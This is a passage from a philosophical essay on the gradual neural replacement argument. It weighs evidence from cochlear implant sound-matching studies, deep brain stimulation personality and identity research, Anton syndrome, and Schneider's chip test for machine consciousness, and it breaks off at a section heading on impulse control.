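Suppose component A of a system multiplies a signal by 6 and passes it to component B, which multiplies it by 2. An input of 1 produces an output of 12. A then fails, and an engineer replaces it with a device that multiplies by 3. The output falls to 6. Over the next few months, B adjusts until it multiplies by 4, and the output returns to 12. Anyone who compared only the system's inputs and outputs before the failure and after the recovery would think the device was a perfect substitute for A, even though it multiplies the signal by half as much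 as A did.

One way to find out is to measure the output immediately after the replacement, before B has adjusted. Another is to reconnect the original A, in which case the adjusted system would produce 24. Surgeons can't do the second test with cochlear implants, because they can't put back dead hair cells. But the first kind of test has a result, which is that adults who once heard normally have trouble with speech when their implants are new.

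B can compensate by rescaling a signal, but it can't recover information the device has discarded. If the device sends the same signal for inputs of 4 and 5, no setting of B will separate them. Context can sometimes supply what is missing. A listener can often guess a blurred word from the rest of the sentence, but a melody offers less help. This may be part of the reason implant users' understanding of speech improves so much while their perception of pitch usually remains poor.

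The adjusted system is also not a functional isomorph of the original, because B now responds differently to the signals it receives, even though the overall output is the same. A patient's behaviour can therefore recover without the fine-grained organization staying the same, as Chalmers's argument requires. This change matters to his argument, though someone who thinks the mind depends only on the broad pattern of inputs and outputs could ignore it.

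Functionalists can reply that if people keep their minds when a crude device replaces some of their cells, they should keep them even more easily when the replacement is exact and the surrounding tissue doesn't have to adapt. On this view, the success of today's implants is more impressive because they are crude, and better implants should strengthen the case.

The counterargument is that people tolerate crude parts because enough living tissue remains to adapt. Suppose a signal passes through ten components that each double it, and engineers replace them one at a time with devices that multiply it by only 1.8. After one replacement, the other nine can restore the output if each increases its effect by about 1.2 per cent. After nine replacements, the one remaining original would have to multiply its effect by about 2.6. After ten, no original remains to compensate, and the output is 35 per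 cent of what it was. Success with one crude part is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with many. Retinal implants already show that living tissue can't always compensate, since they work less well where the retina has degenerated and rewired.

Functionalists can answer that this problem arises only because the devices are inexact. If ten devices each did exactly what the part it replaced did, the output would be unchanged. Artificial duplicates would also be as plastic as neurons, so a brain made of them could go on adapting. Both points are correct, and they protect the thought experiment from the objection. But they assume that exact, adaptable parts are possible. Existing implants are inexact and rely on living tissue to adapt to them, so their success is little evidence for that assumption.

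A biological naturalist can also question the comparison between crude and exact parts. A cochlear implant changes the signals that reach the brain, and people may tolerate this because the living tissue that produces their experience is still there. If so, even a perfect cochlear implant would not show what replacing that tissue would do.

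## Whether people can notice what an implant has changed

Premise 4 of the gradual replacement argument holds that a rational, conscious person's experience would not fade while they went on reporting it as vivid. Joe, the patient halfway through replacement, is imaginary, but implants and brain injuries change what real people experience, sometimes drastically. How well those people notice the change gives some idea of how far to trust introspection in a case as strange as Joe's.

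### Matching an implant to a hearing ear

Most cochlear implant users can describe what they hear but have no normal sound to compare it with, whereas users who are deaf in only one ear can compare it with what their other ear hears. *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants* (Dorman, Natale and Stohl, 2026) reviews more than a decade of experiments with such people. The researchers send a clean recording of speech to the implant and an altered version to the hearing ear. The listener says how the two differ, and a moderator adjusts the altered version, for example by removing high frequencies, raising the pitch or blurring the peaks that distinguish vowels. At the end, the listener rates the match out of ten.

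About a third of listeners can closely match the sound of their implant. In a group of 30 users, ten rated their matches at 9.5 or higher. Half of those ten matches were muffled, and most of the others were fairly clean. One early participant said her implant sounded like someone talking from behind a door, and her match left out all frequencies below 400 hertz and above 1,000 hertz.

A high rating could just mean that the listener is easily satisfied. To check, the researchers gave the same task to people with two normal ears and played a known distortion into one ear. When these listeners rated a match at 9.5 or more, it usually sounded close to the target.

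The matches conflict with how users describe the sound when they have nothing to compare it with. In a survey of 255 users in Hanover, about 20 per cent remembered speech sounding clear soon after the implant was switched on, and 66 per cent called it clear after several years. Descriptions such as "metallic" and "Mickey Mouse-like" became much less common. Yet when six people with short electrode arrays made matches after an average of eight months and again after three years, the matches hardly improved. Five of the six raised the vowel peaks each time, by 80 to 320 hertz at first and by 100 to 500 hertz later. Raising the peaks in this way can make a man's voice sound like a woman's or a child's.

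One experienced user described the implant's sound as clear, detailed, normal and rich. But the sound matched to that person's implant, rated 9.8, was metallic and heavily blurred. Its pitch was 80 hertz too high, and its intonation had only a quarter of the normal range.

Dorman and colleagues suggest that the abnormalities remain in the brain's representation of the sound but stop standing out once the sound is familiar. The user may also have come to use "normal" to mean normal for the implant. Either way, the user did not mention a large and lasting abnormality when describing the sound unaided, but could still notice the distortions through introspection when there was a clean sound to compare.

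Some brains seem to correct the sound itself. In one user with an unusually short insertion, the deepest electrode carried sounds around 291 hertz to nerve fibres that would normally respond to 1,357 hertz. The sound the user chose as a match for the implant was somewhat muffled, but its pitch was only 15 hertz too high. So when someone says an implant has come to sound normal, that report alone doesn't show whether the sound has changed or the person has stopped noticing what is wrong with it.

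### When patients and relatives disagree

Patients can't directly compare their personality before and after deep brain stimulation, so researchers ask relatives as well. Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023), in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, studied 48 people with Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, patients and families gave similar ratings on a questionnaire about apathy, disinhibition and planning. About 16 months after surgery, the families' scores had worsened by an average of 11.7 points. The patients' own scores had worsened by an average of 3.7, which could easily be chance. Levy and colleagues report a significant difference between the patients' and families' ratings, but they put the families' change just short of significance in one place and just past it in another.

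A smaller study is often read the same way, although patients' ratings of themselves did not differ significantly from relatives' ratings of them in a direct comparison. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) found that after three months 17 relatives thought the patients had become less inclined to think before acting, while 20 patients reported no such change in themselves. On another questionnaire, the patients did report a change, rating themselves as less persistent than before.

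Other studies found more agreement. For Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 17 patients and their relatives looked back on how the patient had changed since starting stimulation. Twelve patients and 13 relatives thought the patient had become less outgoing. They disagreed mainly about agreeableness, which eight patients thought had increased and seven relatives thought had decreased. (The paper's abstract gives four relatives.)

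In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked each patient before surgery to name the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour or kindness. They avoided relying on memory by having the patient and a care partner rate those characteristics before the operation and six and 12 months after it. In the 49 pairs who finished, patients' and partners' ratings both rose on average and tended to change together. This need not contradict Levy and colleagues, who asked about problems such as apathy. A patient could keep a valued sense of humour while becoming slower to start things, and notice only that the humour remained.

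When patients and relatives disagree, the relative is not automatically right. Relatives see behaviour, and the strain of caring for someone may affect how they judge it. Misjudging one's own agreeableness is also a different kind of mistake from Joe's. Agreeableness is a pattern in how a person treats others over months, whereas Joe would be wrong about the headache he has now. Pham and colleagues raise the possibility that disturbed circuits involving the frontal lobes reduce people's awareness of their own deficits. This is more troubling for premise 4, because a device that affected those circuits might change a trait and also make the change harder to notice.

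### Blindness that people do not notice

The most extreme errors come from brain injury. Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, describe a 61-year-old man who already had damage at the back of the left side of his brain when he had a haemorrhage at the back of the right side. On his fifth day in hospital, he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and follow simple commands. He didn't blink when something moved towards his eyes, but he told his doctors that he was able to see. When they held up some scissors, he described a white coat. Another time he misidentified a watch and, when corrected, insisted he had named it properly. He acknowledged that he saw poorly only later, as some sight returned. His doctors could not rule out delirium as a contributing cause.

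People with Anton syndrome are blind but deny it or are unaware of it. The syndrome is rare, and *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* notes that most people blinded by damage to the visual cortex do not deny their blindness, so something besides the loss of sight must go wrong in those who do.

People fail to notice partial loss much more often. Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *When visual metacognition fails*, review studies of people who lost half of their visual field, usually after a stroke. Between 19 and 88 per cent of them were unaware of the loss, depending partly on how soon the researchers asked. In a study of 153 people with age-related macular degeneration, the disease whose advanced form PRIMA treats, 56 per cent did not know they had blind areas, some of which were 30 degrees across. One man who had lost all colour vision said everything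 he was shown was greyish, and blamed the lighting. When asked whether colourless food was hard to eat, he said no, because everyone knows spinach is green.

Michel and colleagues propose that to notice a loss of vision, the brain must predict what normal vision would supply, compare that prediction with the signals that arrive, and attribute the mismatch to a fault in its own sight. If no error signal gets through, the person assumes their sight is normal. This may explain why patients often discover their blindness just as some vision comes back, since the returning signals provide something to compare.

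Some people with Anton syndrome may be having vivid mental images and mistaking them for sight. They would then be right that they are having visual experiences and wrong only about their source, which premise 4 allows. But imagery can't be the whole explanation. Michel and colleagues point out that many patients never describe objects that aren't there, and that other blind people hallucinate and still know they are blind.

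Chalmers responded to Anton syndrome by saying that these patients confabulate and that their ability to form beliefs is damaged. That fits the man with the scissors, but it fits people with half a visual field much less well, because they rarely confabulate and often accept the loss once a doctor demonstrates it. Many seem to reason normally and still overlook a very large gap in what they see. If premise 4 means that rational people are always roughly right about their experience, it is too strong. Chalmers can retreat to the narrower claim that a rational person who is attending to a faint experience will not describe it as intense. Overlooking an absence at the edge of vision is a lesser error than mistaking a mild twinge for a throbbing headache.

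### Why Joe is a different case

Each of these people has lost some function or had one change. The implant user cannot tell certain notes apart, the patient's relatives have seen the patient behave differently, and the blind man cannot name a pair of scissors. Researchers found the errors by testing what people could do or by asking someone who had watched them. Joe, by contrast, would name the scissors, pass every eye test and behave at home exactly as he always had.

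In terms of Michel and colleagues' three steps, the difference is that Joe's chips send the rest of his brain just what the missing neurons would have sent, so the signals match his expectations and no error arises. He would report nothing unusual. The theory leaves open whether he is overlooking a change in his experience. A functionalist will say that his experience has not changed, so there is no loss for him to notice.

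Even the matching method would fail to detect a change in what the patient hears if the replacement neurons were perfect duplicates. Suppose surgeons replaced the neurons that serve only the left ear with such duplicates and then asked the patient to match the sound on that side using the right ear. The patient would choose the unaltered recording and rate it ten out of ten whether the sound on the left was as vivid as ever or had faded to a murmur, because the choice depends on signals that the duplicates leave unchanged.

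The same problem affects every kind of report. One hypothesis is that experience depends only on functional organization, and another is that it also requires living neurons. If the replacement is perfect, both predict that the patient will say nothing has changed. Someone who gave the second hypothesis a 40 per cent chance before the operation should therefore still give it 40 per cent after hearing the patient speak.

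If the replacement is imperfect, the patient may well report a change, perhaps that colours look dull. A biological naturalist could say that the chips do not support experience, while a functionalist could say that they send weaker colour signals. Both must accept that some signal has changed, because otherwise the patient would still describe the colours as before. The changed signal is enough to explain the report, whether or not the material of the chips also matters.

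This reasoning assumes that physical events in the brain determine what a person says. If experience were non-physical and influenced neurons, losing it could change a patient's behaviour even when every chip worked correctly, and premise 2 (unchanged organization and behaviour) would be false. A patient's report that experience was fading would then be evidence that it was. But neither functionalism nor biological naturalism requires such an influence, and engineers who heard the report would first suspect a faulty chip.

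### The chip test

Susan Schneider has proposed using introspection to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe her chip test, which she presented in a 2019 book. In the test, doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small part of a person's brain and have a chip take over its function. The person then introspects and reports whether any part of their experience has gone. If they report a loss, the procedure stops. Otherwise the chip passes, and the doctors move on to the next part. The test succeeds completely if the doctors replace the whole brain with silicon and the person never notices a loss.

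Schneider wants a test because she thinks a silicon brain might talk about its experiences without having any. Silicon and carbon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, and might differ in ways that matter to consciousness. The brain also does much of its sophisticated work unconsciously, so skilled processing doesn't guarantee experience. She would therefore not trust a fully silicon person's claim to be conscious, but she would trust the same claim from someone with one small replacement, because replacing a single small part is unlikely to eliminate consciousness.

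Udell and Schwitzgebel object that this combination of doubt and trust is unstable. Someone who doubts the word of the fully silicon person needs a reason to believe the person who is 90 or 50 per cent silicon, and the test supplies none. Going slowly does not help, since people can become mistaken gradually. The reports might be more trustworthy if the loss were sure to come early, while the brain was still mostly biological, but nothing guarantees this.

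Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection does not depend on one theory of introspection. Some philosophers think that genuine introspection contains the experience it is about and so can't be mistaken. On that view, a doubter should wonder whether the partly silicon person is introspecting at all or just producing the same words through a different process. Others think introspection is an ordinary process that gathers information and can fail. For this second view, Udell and Schwitzgebel use a model like the one Schwitzgebel raised against dancing qualia. The introspection module checks a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst, and a chip returns the signal that the living tissue would have sent. The person sincerely concludes that they still feel thirsty, but a doubter should suspect that the chip sent the signal without producing the feeling.

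Udell and Schwitzgebel call the result an audience problem. People who are confident that silicon can support consciousness don't need the test, and people who doubt it have the same grounds for doubting the reports.

Schneider anticipated part of this in 2016, when she discussed "sham" chips, which someone might build to send the rest of the brain false signals that nothing was wrong. She judged them difficult and unlikely. But the makers of the chip in the thirst example weren't trying to deceive the rest of the brain. They simply succeeded in copying the signals the region sends to other regions, which any good replacement should do.

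Schneider also holds that chips will never match neurons at the finest scale, so the test does not involve perfect duplicates. An inexact chip could leave a trace for introspection to find, but the person would be detecting a difference in the chip's signals. A chip could lack experience and send good signals, or support experience and send poor ones. Schneider accepts a version of the second possibility, since she says that one failure might be the engineers' fault and that only a long record of failures would count against silicon. Even a long record might show only that silicon is bad at doing what neurons do.

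Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for the procedure. On some theories, consciousness depends on how the brain's parts interact, not just on what the person says and does. A machine could imitate a person's behaviour with different internal workings, and replacing the brain part by part, with checks along the way, might reveal this difference more readily than replacing it all at once. The test would then check the brain's organization, and we would need a theory of consciousness to interpret the result.

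### What patient reports can establish

The limit applies when people disagree about whether a replaced part supports experience. Current patients' reports can still be informative. Functionalists and biological naturalists agree that a cochlear implant user with a living brain is conscious, so both can treat what the user says as evidence about how things sound through the implant.

Researchers can check such reports by changing the device. When Dorman and colleagues switched off five users' deepest electrodes, the users' matches shifted upwards in frequency, as expected. In another experiment, 18 users rated how muffled a man's voice sounded, giving it 5.9 out of ten. Boosting the middle frequencies lowered the rating in steps to 2.1. In *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023) used 12 people's pitch matches to reassign the frequency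 bands of their sound processors.

Patients' reports are also evidence about premise 1, the possibility of an artificial duplicate, but noticing a difference is stronger evidence than noticing none. If a patient reliably notices a difference when a device is switched in, the device is not doing everything the original tissue did. A patient who notices nothing may have a device that matches well, or may have missed the difference, as many people miss the loss of half their visual field. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by asking before the patient gets used to the device, providing a direct comparison where one exists, and testing what the patient can do.

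## Personality and identity after deep brain stimulation

Patients sometimes say that deep brain stimulation has made them a different person, or that it has restored the person they used to be. They may mean several things, and only one bears directly on whether anyone could survive the gradual replacement of their brain.

### What "a different person" can mean

A personality trait is a fairly stable pattern in how someone feels, thinks and behaves. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). One woman found that she had become short-tempered, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that she had not been like this before.

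Mood can change after deep brain stimulation while personality traits stay the same. Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 patients with various conditions for *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains*, and one patient reported having "the same personality, but just happier".

Narrative identity is a person's own account of who they are and how the events of their life connect. A man whom de Haan and colleagues call Adrian developed OCD at 13 and lived with it for more than 40 years. He changed within minutes of the stimulator being turned on, and he now divides his life into "Adrian-1", before the operation, and "Adrian-2", after it. He used to listen mainly to the music of his youth, such as the Rolling Stones, and now prefers Johnny Cash.

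Patients can feel that a change is authentic, meaning that it expresses who they really are, without liking it. A woman called Janet in the same study lost friends after the operation because she had started speaking her mind. She also became less interested in other people, which bothered her. Yet she thought this was who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others.

Numerical identity means being the same person over time, however much that person changes. Adrian-1 and Adrian-2 are numerically identical if the man who had the operation is the same man who now listens to Johnny Cash.

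### The interviews behind the concern

Much of the debate goes back to *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2006), which followed 29 patients from before surgery until 18 to 24 months after it. The patients moved much better, and their daily activities and quality of life improved, but their social adjustment did not. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work.

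According to de Haan and colleagues, 19 of the 29 patients also described feeling strange and unfamiliar to themselves. One said, "I don't feel like myself anymore." Some of the 19 were also clinically apathetic. Later writers sometimes say that only three patients no longer felt like themselves, perhaps because they confuse them with the three who had difficulty accepting the device in their bodies. One of those three came to accept it after making an artwork from an X-ray of her chest.

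In a companion paper, *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease* (2006), Agid, Schüpbach and colleagues urged doctors to consider patients' psychological and social circumstances both before and after surgery.

For "I Miss Being Me" (2017), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, reports that the team found two forms of self-estrangement, both involving an involuntary shift in character. In the deteriorative form, patients feel powerless and feel that their self has got worse. In the restorative form, they feel that parts of their pre-illness self have returned. The form a patient experienced seemed linked to how they had seen themselves in relation to their illness before surgery.

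Gilbert later reported that eight of 17 patients had noticed changes in themselves, ranging from a single episode to a persistent state. But "self-estrangement" in this research includes welcome changes, so such a figure does not measure how many patients were distressed. It may also omit some changes, since one participant in the 2017 study felt no different but other people had described the participant as "a bit different".

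Neither study compared its patients with similar people who had not had surgery, so the interviews show that some patients feel changed but can't show why.

### The argument over the evidence

In 2018, Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that neuroethicists had built far too much on findings like these. They searched for papers about the effects of stimulation on personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity and the self. They found a growing number of theoretical papers but a critical lack of primary studies to support them, and called the result a bubble. Gilbert had not ignored the problem, since he had led one of the main interview studies himself.

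Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen discuss the many replies to the article in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020). Some critics tried to clarify the concepts, some presented new evidence, and others objected to how the review was done. The three still consider unintended changes a critical ethical concern. But they add that if patients delay or refuse a useful operation because of unfounded claims in the literature, the people who made those claims bear great responsibility.

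Pugh and four colleagues were among those who replied, in a paper whose title described the bubble as deflated but not burst. In his later article, Pugh accepts that the evidence may be limited but argues that a change can matter morally even if it is rare and its cause is uncertain. He also thinks that grouping personality, identity, authenticity and the rest under one label has distorted the debate, because a threat to one may not threaten the others.

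These positions are compatible because a rare change can be serious enough for surgeons to warn patients about it without supporting the claim that stimulation typically changes people. Pugh also discusses an argument by Robyn Bluhm and colleagues that the extreme cases philosophers often cite, such as patients who became manic, differ in kind from the ordinary difficulty of adjusting to treatment. If they are right, a few dramatic case reports don't illustrate what most patients go through.

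### What personality questionnaires find

Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the studies that had measured personality before or after stimulation. Most used trait questionnaires, and they found very little evidence that any trait changes. Where one study reported a change, others usually did not. For example, the drop in persistence that Pham and colleagues reported did not appear in two other studies. For impulsivity, one study found an increase, one found mixed results and one found no change.

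The studies were mostly small, so they would probably have detected only strong effects. Only one was a randomised trial, and it assigned patients to stimulation of one of two brain areas, so even this trial had no group without stimulation. It found no change in neuroticism or conscientiousness and mixed results for extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

Questionnaires can also miss changes that patients and families notice. De Haan and colleagues describe a study in which Catharine Lewis and colleagues gave personality scales to 27 people with Parkinson's disease and interviewed them and their caregivers. Six patients thought their own personality had changed, and ten caregivers (43.5 per cent of those who answered) thought the patient's had. Caregivers described patients as "behaving like a teenager", more selfish, quieter, or more open and talkative. The scales did not detect these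 changes. An average score could also stay the same while many individuals change, if some become quieter and others more talkative.

One weakness of the interviews is that Lewis and colleagues began by asking whether the patient's personality had changed, yes or no, and apparently followed up only when the answer was yes. De Haan and colleagues point out that a patient who felt more like their old self might well have said no. In their own study, some patients said they had changed completely and others said they had not changed at all, but both groups meant that they had become more themselves.

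Wilt and colleagues found more consistent results when researchers asked what patients could now do. Patients generally felt better able to pursue leisure activities, social life and work. Few studies had looked at narrative identity, and they found that some patients felt better about who they were and others felt worse.

### Interviews before and after surgery

In many interview studies, researchers spoke to patients only after surgery, so patients had to remember what they had been like before. Merner and colleagues interviewed their 21 patients before stimulation began and again about six months after the operation. Eight had Parkinson's disease, five had OCD, four had Tourette's syndrome, three had essential tremor and one had dystonia. All were in trials of adaptive stimulation, though some had not yet had the adaptive function switched on.

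Ten of the 21 described a change in their sense of identity. Six said they had returned to who they were before their illness, and two said they were on their way there. Another described getting used to "the new me", and said there was another new me each time someone reprogrammed the device. The tenth had become less driven in business and did not know whether the device or age was the cause. The other eleven reported no clear change in identity, although one was unsure whether changes in her personality had made her a different person. She said she had no identity from before her OCD to return to.

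None of the patients regretted the operation. Some mentioned unwanted effects, such as anxiety or becoming more emotional, but these were few and often temporary. Merner and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the idea that stimulation substantially harms personality. But the sample is too small to rule out less common harms. If 5 per cent of patients suffered a lasting unwanted change, about a third of random samples of 21 would include nobody affected. The researchers also did not interview relatives, who sometimes notice changes that patients miss.

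A smaller study by Thomson and colleagues, *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, did include relatives. They interviewed 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. Some patients regained the self they had before the illness. Others changed in ways that directly affected their caregivers, and these changes were most pronounced when the disease was also progressing.

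Few patients in these studies seem to feel that the device itself is alien. One man in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a 2021 study of patients and family caregivers, called himself a cyborg but did not feel lost or alienated. He was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. None of the patients studied by de Haan and colleagues felt alienated by the implant, and one compared it to an artificial hip, which people forget they have.

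People may also have expectations about how a device will affect their identity before they receive it. In interviews published in 2024, researchers asked adolescents with OCD and their parents or caregivers what they thought stimulation would do. All the adolescents and half of the caregivers expected significant effects on the patient's identity. Many of the adolescents looked forward to finding out who they were without OCD, while others worried about losing authenticity or control. Half thought relief from symptoms could make social life easier, and half thought the treatment could bring more stigma. These predictions aren't evidence of what stimulation does, but they show why a patient's later account may partly reflect earlier hopes or fears.

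*Deep Brain Stimulation*, the newest review of the subject, still describes effects on personality and identity as less well understood than those on mood. It reports that some patients feel like their earlier selves again, while others become impulsive or see themselves differently, changes that are often more obvious to caregivers than to the patients.

### What might have caused a change

If a man with Parkinson's disease becomes apathetic in the year after his operation, there are several possible causes. The current may have spread from the circuits for movement to neighbouring circuits for motivation. His doctors have probably also reduced his dopamine medication, which Wilt and colleagues note can bring on apathy. The disease has also had a year to progress, and estimates of how many people with Parkinson's disease become apathetic range from 17 to 70 per cent. Or he may be struggling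 to adjust to a life that no longer revolves around being ill.

Relief from symptoms can also change how someone behaves. One of de Haan and colleagues' patients was less anxious, so she went to her sister-in-law's birthday party, which she would once have avoided, though she still hated it. Stimulation may have made her more sociable only by making her less ill, in which case any equally effective treatment might have had the same effect.

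The most direct test compares the same person with the device on and off, without telling them which is which. Their medication and disease stage would be the same in both conditions. If the man's apathy reliably lifted with the device off and returned with it on, stimulation would be at least part of the cause.

However, switching off the device brings back his tremor, so he can probably tell whether it is on. The test also can't separate the effects of stimulation from those of symptom relief, because both stop together. And if the apathy developed over months, it may not lift during a short test, so a negative result would not rule out the device as the cause.

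Changing the settings while the treatment keeps working is a better way to separate the effects of stimulation from those of relief from OCD. The woman with the short temper had earlier found that stimulation greatly increased her sex drive. She said it felt as if someone else were standing next to her and having these desires. Her therapist adjusted the settings, and she reported, "now it's me again". If her OCD was no worse afterwards, relief from it could not have caused her increased sex drive. Adrian's compulsions returned immediately at every other setting his doctors tried, so nobody could find out whether his new behaviour came from the current or from being free of OCD.

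Other comparisons could test the remaining explanations. If the man's apathy eased when doctors restored his earlier dose of medication and kept the stimulation constant, the reduced dose probably caused it. Researchers could estimate the effect of the disease by following similar patients who took only medication over the same period. They could study adjustment in people who recovered suddenly from a long illness without brain stimulation. Patients have described similar difficulties after heart surgery, which suggests that sudden recovery can be disorienting by itself.

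Studies also need to control for patients' expectations. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial in which 15 people with depression received real stimulation and 14 had the operation but received only sham stimulation. After 16 weeks, three people receiving real stimulation and two receiving sham stimulation had responded. Another trial, with 16 patients, found a difference between real and sham stimulation. Both trials measured depression, but researchers could use a similar design to study personality. De Haan and colleagues' own patients also received cognitive behavioural therapy, which is meant to change how people think and act, so we can't attribute all their changes to stimulation.

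### Restoring a true self

Thirteen of de Haan and colleagues' 18 patients felt they had become more themselves. Four felt unchanged, and the woman with the short temper felt less herself overall. These figures do not measure how common each experience is, because the researchers deliberately chose a varied group and therapists suggested some of the participants.

The patients had different reasons for saying that their true self had returned. One man's older sister told him she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy she remembered. Adrian noticed that he was doing things his father used to do and concluded that this behaviour must be in his genes. A woman judged her new assertiveness by whether she felt good about it. The sister's observation is the best evidence, because she had known her brother before he became ill and her judgement did not depend on his mood. Feeling good is the weakest,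 because stimulation can improve mood directly.

Even the sister could compare her brother only with the child he had been. OCD often begins early, so many of these patients never lived as adults without it. Adrian said he would have become a totally different person if he had not been ill. Most people with Parkinson's disease, by contrast, were healthy adults for decades. In Merner and colleagues' study, eight patients had recovered or were recovering an earlier identity, and four of them had Parkinson's disease. People who had known those four as healthy adults could in principle check what they said.

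Relatives can disagree with a patient without either being wrong. Adrian's wife was glad that he suffered less, but he now talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he annoyed people. She felt, "This is not the man I married." She may have lost the husband she knew even if he became more like the man he would have been without OCD.

Philosophers disagree about what a true self would be. Pugh describes an essentialist view, on which the true self is a fixed core that people discover, and an existentialist view, on which people create themselves and a change is authentic if they make it their own. Janet seems to take the essentialist view of herself, since she believes that stimulation uncovered who she was. On the existentialist view, her dislike of some of the changes counts against those changes being authentic. Pugh and his colleagues have proposed a combined view, on which people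 have some more or less fixed characteristics but can choose which to develop.

In an influential account, Marya Schechtman argues that people's identities are formed by the stories they tell about themselves. Such a story has to explain how the parts of a person's life are connected and be consistent with basic facts about the world. An abrupt change caused by an electrode is hard to fit into it. Françoise Baylis replies that the patient's choice to have the treatment can explain the change. She adds that if any disruption to a life story threatens identity, so do illness, divorce and having a child.

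De Haan and colleagues object that Schechtman's approach encourages patients to adapt their story when their doctors should be adapting the device. The woman with the increased sex drive could perhaps have fitted it into her account of herself, but it was a side effect, and new settings removed it. This is a strong objection to treating a coherent story as sufficient, though the requirement that the story fit the facts gives some protection. *Losing Meaning* applies that requirement to patients who insist that they haven't changed when their families can see that they have, and whose story may be coherent but false.

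### Why a changed personality is not a new person

Numerical identity concerns whether a person still exists, rather than whether a change in what they are like is authentic. Pugh considers two kinds of theory of numerical identity and concludes that, under both, stimulation is very unlikely to end anyone's numerical identity.

According to one theory, a person is a living human animal and survives as long as the animal does, even if their personality changes. The other kind of theory bases identity on psychological connections, such as remembering an event, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Pugh uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's version, which requires a person to keep, from one day to the next, at least half as many connections as nearly everyone does. To use invented numbers, if nearly everyone keeps at least 10,000 connections overnight, a patient would need to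 keep 5,000. Someone who woke up irritable, with new tastes in music and no interest in old friends, might lose a few hundred. Because the connections form a chain from day to day, a person can also change enormously over many years without ever falling below the threshold.

Patients' complaints that they have changed make sense only if they are still the same people who had the operation. Janet, for example, used to paint and feels that she has lost her creativity. If the operation had replaced her with a new person, that person would never have had the creativity to lose. When patients say they are a different person, they almost always mean that they have changed.

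A personality change after deep brain stimulation is also no objection to gradual replacement, because artificial duplicates would by definition leave the patient's personality as it was. The puzzle about numerical identity is whether the original person could cease to exist even if the personality stayed the same. Cases like Adrian's cannot resolve it, because he changed a great deal while remaining the same living human being.

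## The sense of agency in people with brain implants

Before his operation, Adrian, the man with OCD who divides his life into "Adrian-1" and "Adrian-2", accepted every assignment at work because he was terrified of losing his job. Afterwards, he suddenly refused one. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) reports that he no longer feared being fired and "worried about nothing anymore". Whether the refusal was his own act depends on what makes an action someone's own.

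### Agency, control and autonomy

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions. It differs from actual control, which people have when what they do depends on what they intend, and from autonomy, which means acting on one's own considered values. Adrian controlled what he said to his boss, and nothing suggests that he felt someone else was speaking. It is harder to say whether he acted autonomously. Stimulation may have freed him to do what he had long wanted, or it may have removed the worry that would have made him weigh the risk.

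People can have a sense of agency without control. *Mine Works Better* reviews experiments on brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. In some of them, researchers gave participants sham feedback that showed success regardless of their brain activity, and *Mine Works Better* reports that the participants still experienced agency. In another experiment, people operated a robotic avatar. They rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7 when 80 per cent of their attempts succeeded, and at 4.6 when the researchers added sham successes to bring the success rate to 90 per cent.

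People can also have control without autonomy. Someone with OCD who washes their hands for an hour moves them exactly as they intend, and has to concentrate hard to complete the ritual. But one of de Haan and colleagues' patients described compulsions as "doing something against your own will".

### Mania with mobility, or a clear mind in bed

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood settled and his insight returned, but his movement became so much worse that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that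 controlled both the mania and the movement symptoms.

He could live in a nursing home, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks. His doctors judged that, without stimulation, he was competent to decide. In that state he chose the psychiatric ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

Stimulation gave this man more control over his body but took away much of his autonomy. His decision to accept this seems to have been autonomous, even though it left him unable to make such decisions. It also made it hard for him to change his mind, because his doctors could not rely on what he said while manic, and they would have had to make him bedridden again to ask him while he was competent.

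The case is extreme. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in a later summary, in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, that the gap between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as the patient's disease progressed. The case proves that stimulation can separate control from autonomy, but not that this is common.

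### Impulse control and dopamine drugs

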